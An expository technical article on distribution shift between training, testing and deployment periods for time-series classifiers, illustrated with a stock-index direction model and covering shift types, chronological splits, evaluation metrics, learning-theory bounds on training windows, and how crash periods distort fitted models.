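# Distribution shift between training, testing and deployment periods in time-series classifiers

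## Time-series classifiers, their data windows and the ways data change

A time-series classifier is a model that assigns a class to a sequence of ordered measurements. For example, it might mark a heartbeat trace as normal or abnormal, or use a machine's vibrations to tell whether a bearing is sound or worn. The model learns from past examples that carry the correct class (the label). Distribution shift is a difference between the data from one period and the data from another. It matters because users always apply the classifier to measurements that arrive after its training period.

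A classifier might use a share index's last 20 daily returns to predict whether the index will rise tomorrow. The return on day $t$, $r_t$, is the percentage change in the closing price since the day before. The input window is $X_t = (r_{t-19}, \dots, r_t)$, and the label $Y_t$ is "up" if $r_{t+1}$ is above zero and "down" otherwise. The next example starts one day later, so a year of trading yields about 250 examples. Daniel (2019), in *Financial Time Series Data Processing for Machine Learning*, built a closely related model from the 1993–2019 daily prices of SPY, a fund that tracks the American S&P 500 index.

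### The data windows

Suppose an analyst has index data from 2005 onwards and uses the years 2005 to 2016 as the training window. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match the labels from those years as closely as possible.

The analyst uses the validation window, 2017 and 2018, to compare candidate models, such as a larger network against a smaller one or 20 days of input against 60. The chosen model's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the analyst chose the model for that score. The test window, here 2019 to 2021, gives a fairer estimate because its data played no part in fitting or choosing the model. In practice, though, analysts often see a poor test result, alter the model and test again, which turns the test window into a second validation window. Careful analysts therefore keep a further test period, the hold-out window (here 2022 to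 2024), out of every design choice and use it only once, at the end. The deployment window begins in 2025, when the model starts making real predictions.

With these dates, the pandemic crash of early 2020 falls in the test window. If the analyst had set every boundary two years later, the crash would have fallen in the validation window and influenced the choice of model. *A Multi-criteria Approach to Evolve Sparse Neural Architectures for Stock Market Forecasting* (2021) covers prediction of the NASDAQ index's next-day direction during the pandemic, when the market behaved differently from the pre-pandemic data available for training. Its conclusion mentions possible "data-poisoning" by the older data and recommends frequent updates and a careful choice of training period.

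### Three ways for the data to differ

The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of every combination of input and label: here, of each 20-day history together with a rise or a fall on the following day. It factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

$P(X)$ describes how often each kind of history occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of a rise given that history. $P(Y)$ is the overall share of up days, while $P(X \mid Y)$ describes the histories that precede rises and those that precede falls. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines shift as any difference between the joint distributions of $X$ and $Y$ in training and in use, and classifies shifts by which of these distributions changes.

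Under **covariate shift**, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. If daily moves double in size but each history still implies the same chance of a rise, the index classifier receives kinds of histories that were rare in its training data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives a hospital example in which an updated screening procedure can make a laboratory value that the model relies on scarce and increase the frequency of others that were rare in the training data.

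Accuracy can fall under covariate shift even though the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. In a numerical example by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the input is a single number $x$, and the probability of class 1 rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as $x$ passes zero. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, while the later inputs cluster around −1 and 1. More of the later inputs fall near zero, where the two classes are about equally likely, so even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes. A classifier fitted to the training data can do even worse, because it had few examples near zero from which to learn the boundary between the classes.

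**Label shift** is a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed. For the index, up days might fall from 55% of the total to 45% in a long decline, while the histories that precede rises and falls look as they did before. In a hospital, a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same. Bayes' rule shows what follows for the classifier:

$$\frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{up})}{P(x \mid \text{down})} \times \frac{P(\text{up})}{P(\text{down})}.$$

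If a history $x$ is equally common before rises and before falls, the first ratio on the right is 1, so the chance of a rise equals the overall share of up days, which drops from 55% to 45%. The better answer then changes from "up" to "down". Label shift thus alters some correct answers too, but it multiplies the odds for every history by the same factor, and anyone who knows the new class frequencies can apply that factor to the model's old odds. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes differences in disease prevalence between hospitals as easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models.

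**Concept drift** is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same input should now get a different label and no single factor can correct for the change. Stock indexes are a well-documented case. In *Indexing and Stock Market Serial Dependence Around the World*, Baltussen, van Bekkum and Da (2018) measured the correlation between one day's index return and the next day's across 20 major indexes in 15 countries. It was around 0.05 from 1951, declined from the 1980s, turned negative in the 2000s and stayed negative. They link the decline to the growing popularity of index products such as futures and exchange-traded funds.

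For the running example, this means that a rise today was once very weakly associated with a rise tomorrow, and later with a fall. If returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.05, predicting that tomorrow will move in the same direction as today is right 51.6% of the time. With a correlation of −0.05, the same rule is right 48.4% of the time. A market classifier's advantage over chance is about this small, so a modest drift can eliminate it.

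*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on data from before vaccination to predict COVID-19 deaths would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients had received the vaccine.

Real changes often fit more than one definition. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) classifies rising wages as covariate shift, because applicants' incomes drift upwards. But if a given salary comes to indicate a weaker borrower than it used to, the relation between input and label has changed too. Similarly, replacing a sensor with one that reads slightly high changes both the inputs and what each reading means. A market crash can shift all the factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged in 2012 that such simultaneous changes were rarer than the simple ones and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their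 claim about rarity looks doubtful for markets, but the difficulty of solving simultaneous changes explains why so many methods assume one of the simple cases.

Papers also use the names differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "prior probability shift" to mean label shift, whereas *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) lists the same term as a common name for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The latter paper uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

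Knowing the kind of shift also does not identify its cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that doctors reserve mostly for severely ill patients. If the mix of severity changes and the records omit severity, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes even though the drug works as before. From the records alone, this can look like a change in the drug's effect. A hospital could fix this problem by recording severity, whereas a real change in the drug's effect requires relearning what the drug does.

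### Drifts, breaks, regimes and passing anomalies

Data also change at different speeds. Gradual drift happens over a long period. Webb and colleagues give the example of a recession, in which share prices slowly move to a new pattern, and contrast it with a market crash, which changes the pattern almost at once.

A structural break is a lasting change, at some date, in the process that generates the series. American hospitals went through one when they replaced the ninth edition of the international disease codes with the tenth. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, examined records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the new codes, even though the researchers had merged the codes of both editions into broad common chapters. The switch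 went together with worse predictions of death in hospital. (These were tables of patient characteristics and codes, not raw time series, and the anonymised dates could be off by a year.)

A regime is a state that persists for a time and may come back. Calm and turbulent markets are regimes, and so are the seasons in weather data, which return in a known order. When a regime returns, data from its earlier occurrences may be the best guide available.

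An anomalous period is a bounded stretch of unusual data, after which the process may or may not return to its old state. Webb and colleagues call a short-lived version "blip drift" and give the example of Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving in the United States. A shop's sales that day are unlike those of almost any other day, and the old pattern returns by Tuesday. They distinguish a blip, a run of examples from one temporary state, from an outlier, a single odd example. This distinction is less clear when input windows overlap. One day on which the index loses 10% appears in 20 consecutive input windows, so a single outlier among the returns gives the classifier a run of 20 unusual examples.

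At first, a structural break looks exactly like the start of an anomalous period. Suppose the process moves from state A to state B on some date. After a structural break it stays in B permanently, whereas in an anomalous period it returns to A after, say, 60 days. During those 60 days, any given series of returns has the same probability in both cases, so no statistical test on the series can favour one over the other until the 60 days have passed. Before then, an analyst can only use outside knowledge, such as an announcement that a new coding standard is permanent. Crashes come with no such announcement, and Webb and colleagues describe their onset, duration and size as relatively difficult to predict.

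In the first days after a distribution changes, it may not be clear that anything has changed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that an observer sees the distribution only indirectly, through the samples in a recent window. Ten days after a crash begins, the index classifier has only ten new labels.

Refitting a classifier to a temporary change may reduce its accuracy when the earlier conditions return, unless someone notices and restores the previous version. If the change is lasting and nobody refits the classifier, it continues to classify new data using patterns from a process that no longer exists.

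### What goes wrong when examples are shuffled

In many machine-learning tasks, the standard procedure is to assign examples at random to training, validation and test sets. This is harmless for photographs of unrelated objects, but it causes two problems for time series.

It hides shift. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a collection of image, text and hospital datasets for studying change over time, write the training and test distributions as weighted mixtures of the distributions at each date:

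$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_t \lambda_t^{\text{train}} P_t, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_t \lambda_t^{\text{test}} P_t.$$

Shuffling gives each date the same expected weight in the training and test mixtures, so the two distributions match however much the world changed over the period covered. In the running example, some days of the 2020 crash would fall in the training set and others in the test set. The test score would then measure how well the model fills gaps within the period it was trained on, but a deployed model has to classify data from a later period.

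Shuffling also leaks information, because most test examples then have near-copies in the training set. Daniel points out that two neighbouring 20-day input windows share 19 of their 20 returns. In general, windows of length $L$ that start $s$ steps apart share $(L-s)/L$ of their contents.

How much this inflates the score depends on the labels. Suppose returns are pure noise and the label is whether the index will be higher 20 days from now. Neighbouring labels then also share 19 of their 20 days and agree about 90% of the time. A model that matched each test window to its neighbour in the training set and repeated the neighbour's label would score about 90%, even though the data contain nothing to predict. With the label "rises tomorrow", the same model would score 50%, because neighbouring labels depend on different days. The running example is a mild case in this respect.

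Leakage from overlapping windows is severe in sensor data, since the label often stays the same for many windows in a row. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a study of leakage, varied the overlap between training and test windows in synthetic sequences and found that overlapping samples in the training set artificially raised accuracy. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which classifiers use a smartphone's magnetic readings to work out where a person is walking in a disused mine. An input window could hold 700 readings, about 14 seconds of data, and start just one reading after the start of the previous window, so that the two overlapped by 99.86%.

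Across 112 model designs, median macro precision was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 on an unseen person carrying an unseen phone. Macro precision is the share of a model's predictions of each location that are correct, averaged over all locations. The gaps between these scores come from new devices and new people, not from the passage of time. Overlap between windows also affected scores under the random split. Starting windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered the median by 0.256, though some of that loss must come from the smaller training set that wider spacing leaves.

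The random split inflated the figure and also failed to put the designs in the right order. After Platte and colleagues excluded 16 designs with a deliberately poor input, the ranking under the random split had no detectable relation to the ranking on new phones or new people. Adding the phone's tilt to the full magnetic readings improved results under the random split but worsened them on new phones, so an analyst who relied on the random split would have chosen the design that did worse on them.

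### Splitting by date

The remedy is a chronological split, which divides the series by date, with the earliest data used for training and the latest for testing. The analyst shuffles examples only after this split and only within the training window, where their order no longer matters for the evaluation.

Later data can still leak into training in two ways after the series is split into training and test windows. First, if the analyst rescales every return by the average and spread of the whole series, the training inputs carry information about later volatility. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding such faults in biomedical work, lists this among the subtler forms of look-ahead. Second, with a 20-day-ahead label, the last training examples take their labels from days inside the next window, so the analyst should drop them and leave a gap. Overlap among the inputs at the boundary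 is harmless, because the previous 19 returns are already public on the first test day.

A single split tests a model on only one period, so the result depends heavily on whether that period includes a crash. In walk-forward testing, the analyst trains a model on data up to some date, tests it on the period just after, then moves the date forward and repeats. Yao and colleagues include both a fixed split and a stream in which each successive model is tested on the next few periods, and they report the average and the worst period for each. Such a test is called a backtest if it uses past data and gives the model only what was available at each date.

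Each time the training window moves forward, it can keep either a fixed length of recent history (a rolling window) or all past data (an expanding window).

| Test year | Rolling window (five years) | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2010–2014 | 2010–2014 |
| 2016 | 2011–2015 | 2010–2015 |
| 2017 | 2012–2016 | 2010–2016 |
| 2018 | 2013–2017 | 2010–2017 |

The expanding window offers more examples, and the rolling window offers examples that are more likely to resemble the coming year.

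### Accuracy, MCC and AUC

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is the most natural score and, for an index that rises more often than it falls, a treacherous one. Take 100 days, of which 55 were up days, and a "model" that always answers "up". A confusion matrix sets its answers against the outcomes:

| Prediction | Index rose | Index fell |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 55 | 45 |
| "Down" | 0 | 0 |

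The accuracy is 55%, and the model has no skill whatever, since its answer does not depend on its input. This happens to trained networks as well. Daniel's network, with a 20-day-ahead label, answered "up" for every example in the validation window and scored 0.6859, which was simply the share of "up" labels. Daniel's fix was to remove "up" examples from the training set until the classes were even, after which the retrained network gave both answers. (The fix has a price: it creates a deliberate label shift between the training set and the market.)

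The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells of the matrix. Write $TP$ for rises that the model called correctly, $TN$ for falls that it called correctly, $FP$ for falls that it called "up" and $FN$ for rises that it called "down". Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no association) to 1 (every answer right). For the always-"up" model, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. A second model answers "up" on 60 of the same 100 days and is right on 35 of them, and answers "down" on the other 40 and is right on 20. Its accuracy is also 55%, but its MCC is 0.08, which is a weak positive association.

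AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a model's scores, such as its probabilities of a rise, before they are turned into predictions of up or down. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen up day received a higher score than a randomly chosen down day, with ties counting half. A model that gives every day the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every up day above every down day has an AUC of 1. Yao and colleagues use AUC instead of accuracy for predicting deaths in hospital, where survivors far outnumber the dead.

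The choice of metric affects what a comparison between windows can reveal. If the share of up days falls from 55% to 45%, the model that always predicts "up" loses ten points of accuracy, even though it has no skill in either window. Pure label shift does not change AUC, which depends only on how scores are distributed within each class. However, if a crisis raises all of a model's scores by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, even though the model may now predict "up" every time.

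These scores are all imprecise on a short window. If the model's errors on different days are independent, an accuracy near 55% over 250 trading days has a standard error of about three percentage points. A year of results is therefore barely enough to distinguish such a model from random guessing.

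## What learning theory says about training on old data

Learning theory gives upper limits, or bounds, on the error of a classifier that is trained on data from one period and used in another. These depend on how much the data have changed and how flexible the model is, and some indicate how much history to train on. The bounds apply to prediction in general, and most rely on assumptions that time series violate.

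### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn from labelled data in a "source domain" and then work in a "target domain" with few labels or none. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. For a time-series classifier, the source is the training window and the target is the deployment window. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that the training procedure can choose from, such as all linear rules on the last 20 returns. Then every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

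$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates in the training and deployment windows.

The middle term measures how much the distribution of inputs has changed from $D_S$ to $D_T$, counting only changes that could affect classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the inputs in each window. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs of classifiers. Estimating this difference requires no labels, so an analyst can do it by training a second model to predict which window each input came from. If the best such model has 75% accuracy on equal numbers of inputs from each window, half the divergence is about $2 \times 0.75 - 1 = 0.5$, and if it has only 50% accuracy,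 half the divergence is zero.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. In the deployment window, $h$ can be wrong only on inputs where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there can exceed the rate in the training window by at most half the divergence. In the training window, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

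Concept drift increases $\lambda$. Suppose a factory counts a bearing as worn when its vibration level exceeds 7, and a classifier learns this rule perfectly. The factory then lowers the threshold to 5. The bearings vibrate as before, so the divergence is zero. But 10% of readings fall between 5 and 7, and any classifier gets each of them wrong under either the old threshold or the new one, so $\lambda$ is 0.10. The old classifier's error rate rises from 0 to 0.10, the most the bound allows.

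No amount of unlabelled vibration data would reveal this change, because $\lambda$ depends on the new labels. A small divergence is therefore reassuring only if there is already reason to think that one rule works in both periods. Ben-David and colleagues make that assumption explicit. They write that if even the best joint classifier does badly, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

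For markets the bound is much less informative, because $\lambda$ includes the noise in the labels. If a classifier's only input is today's return, and the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.05, the best rule is wrong 48.4% of the time, as calculated earlier. Even if nothing changes between the windows, $\lambda$ is twice that, or 0.968, and the bound on the error rate is 1.45, which rules out nothing because error rates cannot exceed 1. If the correlation flips to −0.05, $\lambda$ rises only to 1, so the bound barely distinguishes a stable market from one whose pattern has reversed.

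There is also a cost to estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each window, the bound gains a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of $\mathcal{H}$: it is the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can assign every possible combination of labels. For linear rules on 20 returns it is 21. With a year of inputs from each window and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term alone is about 4. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about a million trading days. The bound is useful for explaining how a classifier can fail in a new period, but few analysts could use it to predict an error rate.

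Once some new labels arrive, the analyst can train on both periods, giving weight $\alpha$ to the error on new examples and $1-\alpha$ to the error on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues show that this weighted error differs from the true new-period error by at most $(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of half the divergence and $\lambda$. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks this bound but makes the result depend more on the small, noisy sample of new examples.

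### The best window under steady drift

The same conflict arises when data change a little every day. A model trained on only the last month has too few examples, and one trained on 20 years learns partly from conditions that no longer hold.

In 1998 Philip Long showed that if the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, a learner can keep its excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best classifier in the class, to the order of $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. Barve and Long proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. These results measured drift by the $L_1$ distance, which counts every difference between two distributions. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) summarises this earlier work and derives a bound that instead uses the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class.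 The discrepancy ignores changes that affect no model's loss, so it gives a tighter bound.

A simplified version of these bounds limits the excess error after training on the last $n$ days to

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{n}} + Bn .$$

The first term is the estimation error, which falls as examples accumulate, and $A$ grows with the square root of the VC dimension. The second is the cost of outdated data, where $B$ is the drift per day. Setting the derivative to zero gives $A/(2n^{3/2}) = B$, so the best window is

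$$n^* = \left(\frac{A}{2B}\right)^{2/3}.$$

| $A$ | $B$ | Best window (days) | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{10}$ | 0.0001 | 630 | 0.19 |
| $\sqrt{10}$ | 0.001 | 136 | 0.41 |
| $\sqrt{40}$ | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.30 |

Drift that is ten times faster shortens the best window by a factor of about 4.6. A class with four times the VC dimension needs a window about 1.6 times as long. The window length only has to be roughly right. In the first row, halving or doubling the window raises the limit from 0.19 to only 0.21 or 0.22.

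These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is not a fitted law. An excess error of 0.19 is more than ten times the 1.6-point advantage over chance in the market example, so the limit cannot show whether a market classifier will work. The direction of the effects is more dependable. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a study of models that learn continually, derives the best window length for a simple linear model under continuous drift. In its simulations, overly long windows added bias, and the best length shrank towards one as drift increased.

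The term $Bn$ is also a worst case in which every day's change moves the data further from where they started. This doesn't hold when regimes recur. After a crisis ends, the market may resemble its state two years ago more than its state two months ago. An unbroken window ending today cannot include the older data without also including the crisis.

In practice, nobody knows $B$. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, gave an algorithm that needs neither $B$ nor an estimate of the drift. It starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares each classifier's error rate over the last $r$ examples with its error rate over the last $2r$, and takes the largest gap across the class. If chance could explain that gap, it doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops and keeps $r$. They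 proved that the resulting error limit is within a constant factor of the limit for the best window, apart from a very small logarithmic term.

Daily data gives samples small enough that the constant factor matters a great deal. The algorithm stops only if the gap exceeds four times its allowance for sampling error. Because the last $r$ examples make up half of the last $2r$, the gap can never be more than 0.5. If that allowance is $\sqrt{10/r}$, four times it stays above 0.5 until $r$ reaches 640. The algorithm tries only powers of two, so given enough history, it would choose a window of at least 1,024 trading days, or about four years, even if the relation between returns and labels had reversed completely last month.

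### Why complex models suffer more from old data

The formula above assumes a fixed class of models. In practice, an analyst also chooses the class, and a more flexible one may fit the current pattern better but need more past data to train.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, a paper first released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, put both choices into one bound. Their task is regression: the model predicts the size of a return, and squared error measures the result. For a model $\hat f$ from class $\mathcal{F}$, trained on the last $k$ periods, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

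$$E(\hat f) \le C\left[E^*(\mathcal{F}) + M^2\left(R_k + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N_k}\right) + M^2\, V_k\right].$$

$E(\hat f)$ is how much the model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor today, and $E^*(\mathcal{F})$ is the smallest such excess any model in the class achieves. $N_k$ is the number of training examples, $M$ is a cap on the size of returns and predictions, and $C$ is a constant.

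The first term is misspecification, the error that remains even with the best model in the class. A straight line fitted to a curved relation has this error however much data is available. The second is statistical uncertainty, where $R_k$ measures how well the near-optimal models in the class can fit random noise. For linear models with $d$ inputs, $R_k$ is at most proportional to $d/N_k$. The third is non-stationarity, where $V_k$ is the largest total variation distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the window. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

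A more complex model class has less misspecification but more statistical uncertainty. Reducing that uncertainty requires a longer training window, which is more likely to include data unlike today's. A complex model can therefore be less accurate than a simple one on a changing series, even if it would be more accurate on a stable one. In the backtest by Capponi and colleagues, a linear model trained on 64 recent months outperformed a random forest trained on all past data in most of 17 industries during three recessions.

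They work through an example in which the return depends on one input $x$ through a line plus a small wave of height $\gamma$, and the slope of the line changes by $\eta$ each period. A linear model cannot fit the wave, so it has a misspecification error of about $\gamma^2$. A kernel model, which can represent smooth curves, has none, but its statistical uncertainty falls only as $k^{-2/3}$, against $k^{-1}$ for the linear model. Balancing each against a drift term of $k\eta$ gives:

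| Model | Best window | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\eta^{-1/2}$ | $\gamma^2 + \eta^{1/2}$ |
| Kernel | $\eta^{-3/5}$ | $\eta^{2/5}$ |

With $\eta = 0.0001$ and all constants set to 1, the windows are 100 periods for the linear model and about 250 for the kernel model. The kernel model has the lower limit when the wave is large relative to the drift, roughly when $\gamma$ exceeds $\eta^{1/5}$, or 0.16 here. For smaller waves, the linear model has the lower limit because its misspecification adds less error than the extra history the kernel model requires.

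A model can have many parameters without being complex in this sense. Capponi and colleagues show that some kernel models with infinitely many features have an uncertainty term of only about $\log(N_k)/N_k$, because a few features account for nearly all the variation. By this reasoning, a large neural network might need less history than its parameter count suggests, though the bound does not determine how much less.

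Capponi and colleagues also prove that the non-stationarity term is unavoidable in the worst case. If an analyst knows only that past distributions lie within a distance $V$ of today's, no method can guarantee an error below the order of $V$. The error on a particular series may be much lower. A more refined bound in their appendix separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and returns, and counts the latter as a squared distance. In the example, this changes the drift term from $k\eta$ to about $(k\eta)^2$. The windows that minimise the bound are then roughly 460 periods for the linear model, over four times as long as before, and 1,000 for the kernel model. Both bounds are valid, but they lead to very different windows for the same series, and the window that minimises an upper bound need not minimise the error.

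### When data from before a break still help

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that keeping data from before a structural break can improve forecasts from linear regression. The older data add bias but reduce the variance of the estimates.

The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose observations have a noise variance of 1, and 50 have arrived since the break. Their average has an expected squared error of $1/50 = 0.020$. If the analyst adds $m$ observations from before the break, when the mean differed by $s$, the expected squared error becomes

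$$\frac{1}{m+50} + \left(\frac{m s}{m+50}\right)^2 .$$

With $m = 50$, the variance halves to 0.010 and the bias is half the shift. For a shift of 0.1, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the total falls to 0.0125. For a shift of 0.3, the squared bias is 0.0225 and the total rises to 0.0325. At a shift of 0.2, the total is the same with or without the old data.

The best number of old observations depends heavily on how far the mean moved. If it moved by 0.1, every additional old observation reduces the error, so the analyst should use the whole history. If it moved by 0.3, the best number is six, which reduces the error only slightly, from 0.020 to 0.019.

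In the regression setting, Pesaran and Timmermann found that the best share of pre-break data is larger when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, and when the noise variance rises at the break. The last condition matters for crashes, which usually bring higher volatility. Suppose the variance in the example rises from 1 to 4 at the break. The 50 new observations alone then give a squared error of 0.080, and adding 50 old ones lowers it to 0.0475, even with the larger shift of 0.3. After a crash, new data are the most relevant but also noisier, so including old data may reduce the total error despite adding bias.

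To exploit this, an analyst must know when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of choosing the window, running 5,000 simulations per setting. A method that estimated the trade-off directly generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break. It depends on estimates of the break's date and size, which are often poor. In one setting with a small break after observation 25 of 100, the average estimated date was observation 16. The trade-off method did better than using only post-break data when only the noise variance changed, although using the full history usually did best in that case. All these calculations assume that no further break occurs in the forecast period.

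Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, show why bounds based on discrepancy can wrongly favor discarding old data. In their linear regression example, the noise variance changes over time but the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. The best predictor therefore stays the same, so all the old data remain useful, and training on the full history gives the same error rate as if nothing had changed. The discrepancy still grows, because every model's squared error rises with the noise, and this increase raises the bound's penalty for old data. The increase is irrelevant to choosing a model, because it affects all models equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

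Brock and Nagler also show that when the best linear predictor does move, the excess error grows with the square of the movement, while the discrepancy grows linearly. A small drift therefore adds much less error than discrepancy bounds allow. Their results are for squared error, and a classifier may behave differently because a small change in an estimated probability changes its answer only if the probability crosses the decision threshold.

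### Dependent data and the timing of crises

Ben-David and colleagues, Mohri and Muñoz Medina, Mazzetto and Upfal, and Capponi and colleagues all assume independent examples in their main results. Examples with overlapping input windows violate this assumption, and so do turbulent days, which tend to cluster. A thousand such examples therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

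Theorists handle dependence between observations with mixing conditions, which require it to fade as the observations get further apart in time. Kuznetsov and Mohri established the first bounds for forecasting series that are both mixing and non-stationary, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025). Hanneke and Yang extended the theory of drift to dependent data in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015). *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) separated the effect of drift from the difficulty of learning and obtained faster rates than several earlier analyses for series whose dependence fades slowly.

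These bounds are difficult to use on real data. According to *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026), this is because analysts can rarely estimate how fast the dependence fades, and because the constants are loose when regimes shift.

Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives a version whose quantities are easier to interpret. Poudel assumes that the market switches at random between a calm and a crisis regime, and divides the data into blocks long enough to be nearly independent. If calm spells last 500 trading days on average and crises last 50, the formula requires blocks of 465 days, so ten years of daily data, or 2,500 days, provide only five blocks. The count is conservative, but ten years would typically contain only four or five crises, so an analyst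 has few separate examples of how a crisis affects the classifier.

Poudel also derives an exact expression for the change in error between training and deployment, for a classifier whose data within each regime stay the same:

$$\text{change in error} = (\text{future crisis share} - \text{training crisis share}) \times (\text{crisis error} - \text{calm error}).$$

If 5% of the training days and 40% of the deployment days fall in a crisis, and the classifier is wrong on 45% of calm days and 55% of crisis days, its error rate rises by $0.35 \times 0.10$, or 3.5 percentage points, from training to deployment. By the formula, either a training mix that resembles the future or a model that works equally well in both regimes would reduce this increase.

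The first remedy requires a forecast of the future mix. On 25 years of global equity indices, Poudel computed a penalty from the crisis share that actually followed each training window. This penalty tracked changes in error well, with a rank correlation of 0.729. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the training data alone, the correlation was not significant. Training data could show how inputs differ between crises and calm periods, but could not reliably indicate when the next crisis would come.

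Poudel constructs two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods and differ in a crisis. An analyst cannot tell from calm data which world they are in, so any model trained only on calm data must do badly in at least one world when the crisis arrives. Only examples from a crisis can reduce this error, however much calm data the model is trained on.

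## How a short anomalous period distorts a fitted classifier

A model cannot learn how a crash behaves without crash data, but a few weeks of such data can dominate the fit. The kind of damage depends on which data window contains the anomalous period. For example, an index's daily returns might average zero over 500 days, with a standard deviation of 1% on 475 ordinary days and 5% on 25 consecutive crash days.

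### In the training window

Training usually begins by rescaling each input, most often by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The pooled variance of the 500 returns is

$$\frac{475 \times 1^2 + 25 \times 5^2}{500} = 2.2,$$

so the pooled standard deviation is 1.48%. The crash supplies 57% of the variance from 5% of the days. An ordinary 1% move, which would have scaled to 1 without the crash, now scales to 0.67. Rescaling everything to the range from 0 to 1 is more fragile still, because that range depends only on the two most extreme days. If the crash includes a fall of 12% and a rise of 9%, all moves between −1% and 1% occupy less than a tenth of the range. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns of the same compression in network data, where a few connections last far longer than the rest.

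A linear model can undo the compression by making its weight 1.48 times as large. But many training procedures penalise squared weights, and the penalty would then be 2.2 times as large, so the fitted model responds less to ordinary moves. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, returns now count for less in the distances than inputs that the crash did not stretch. Decision trees avoid both effects because they use only the order of the values.

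Indicators computed over several days spread the crash further. The networks in *A Multi-criteria Approach to Evolve Sparse Neural Architectures for Stock Market Forecasting* use many indicators with spans of 5 to 20 days. A one-day fall of 10% lowers a 20-day average return by half a percentage point on that day and for 19 more days. When the crash day leaves the window, the average jumps back even if the market hasn't moved. An exponential moving average never drops the day completely. In the 20-day version, the crash day still has 15% of its original weight after 19 days.

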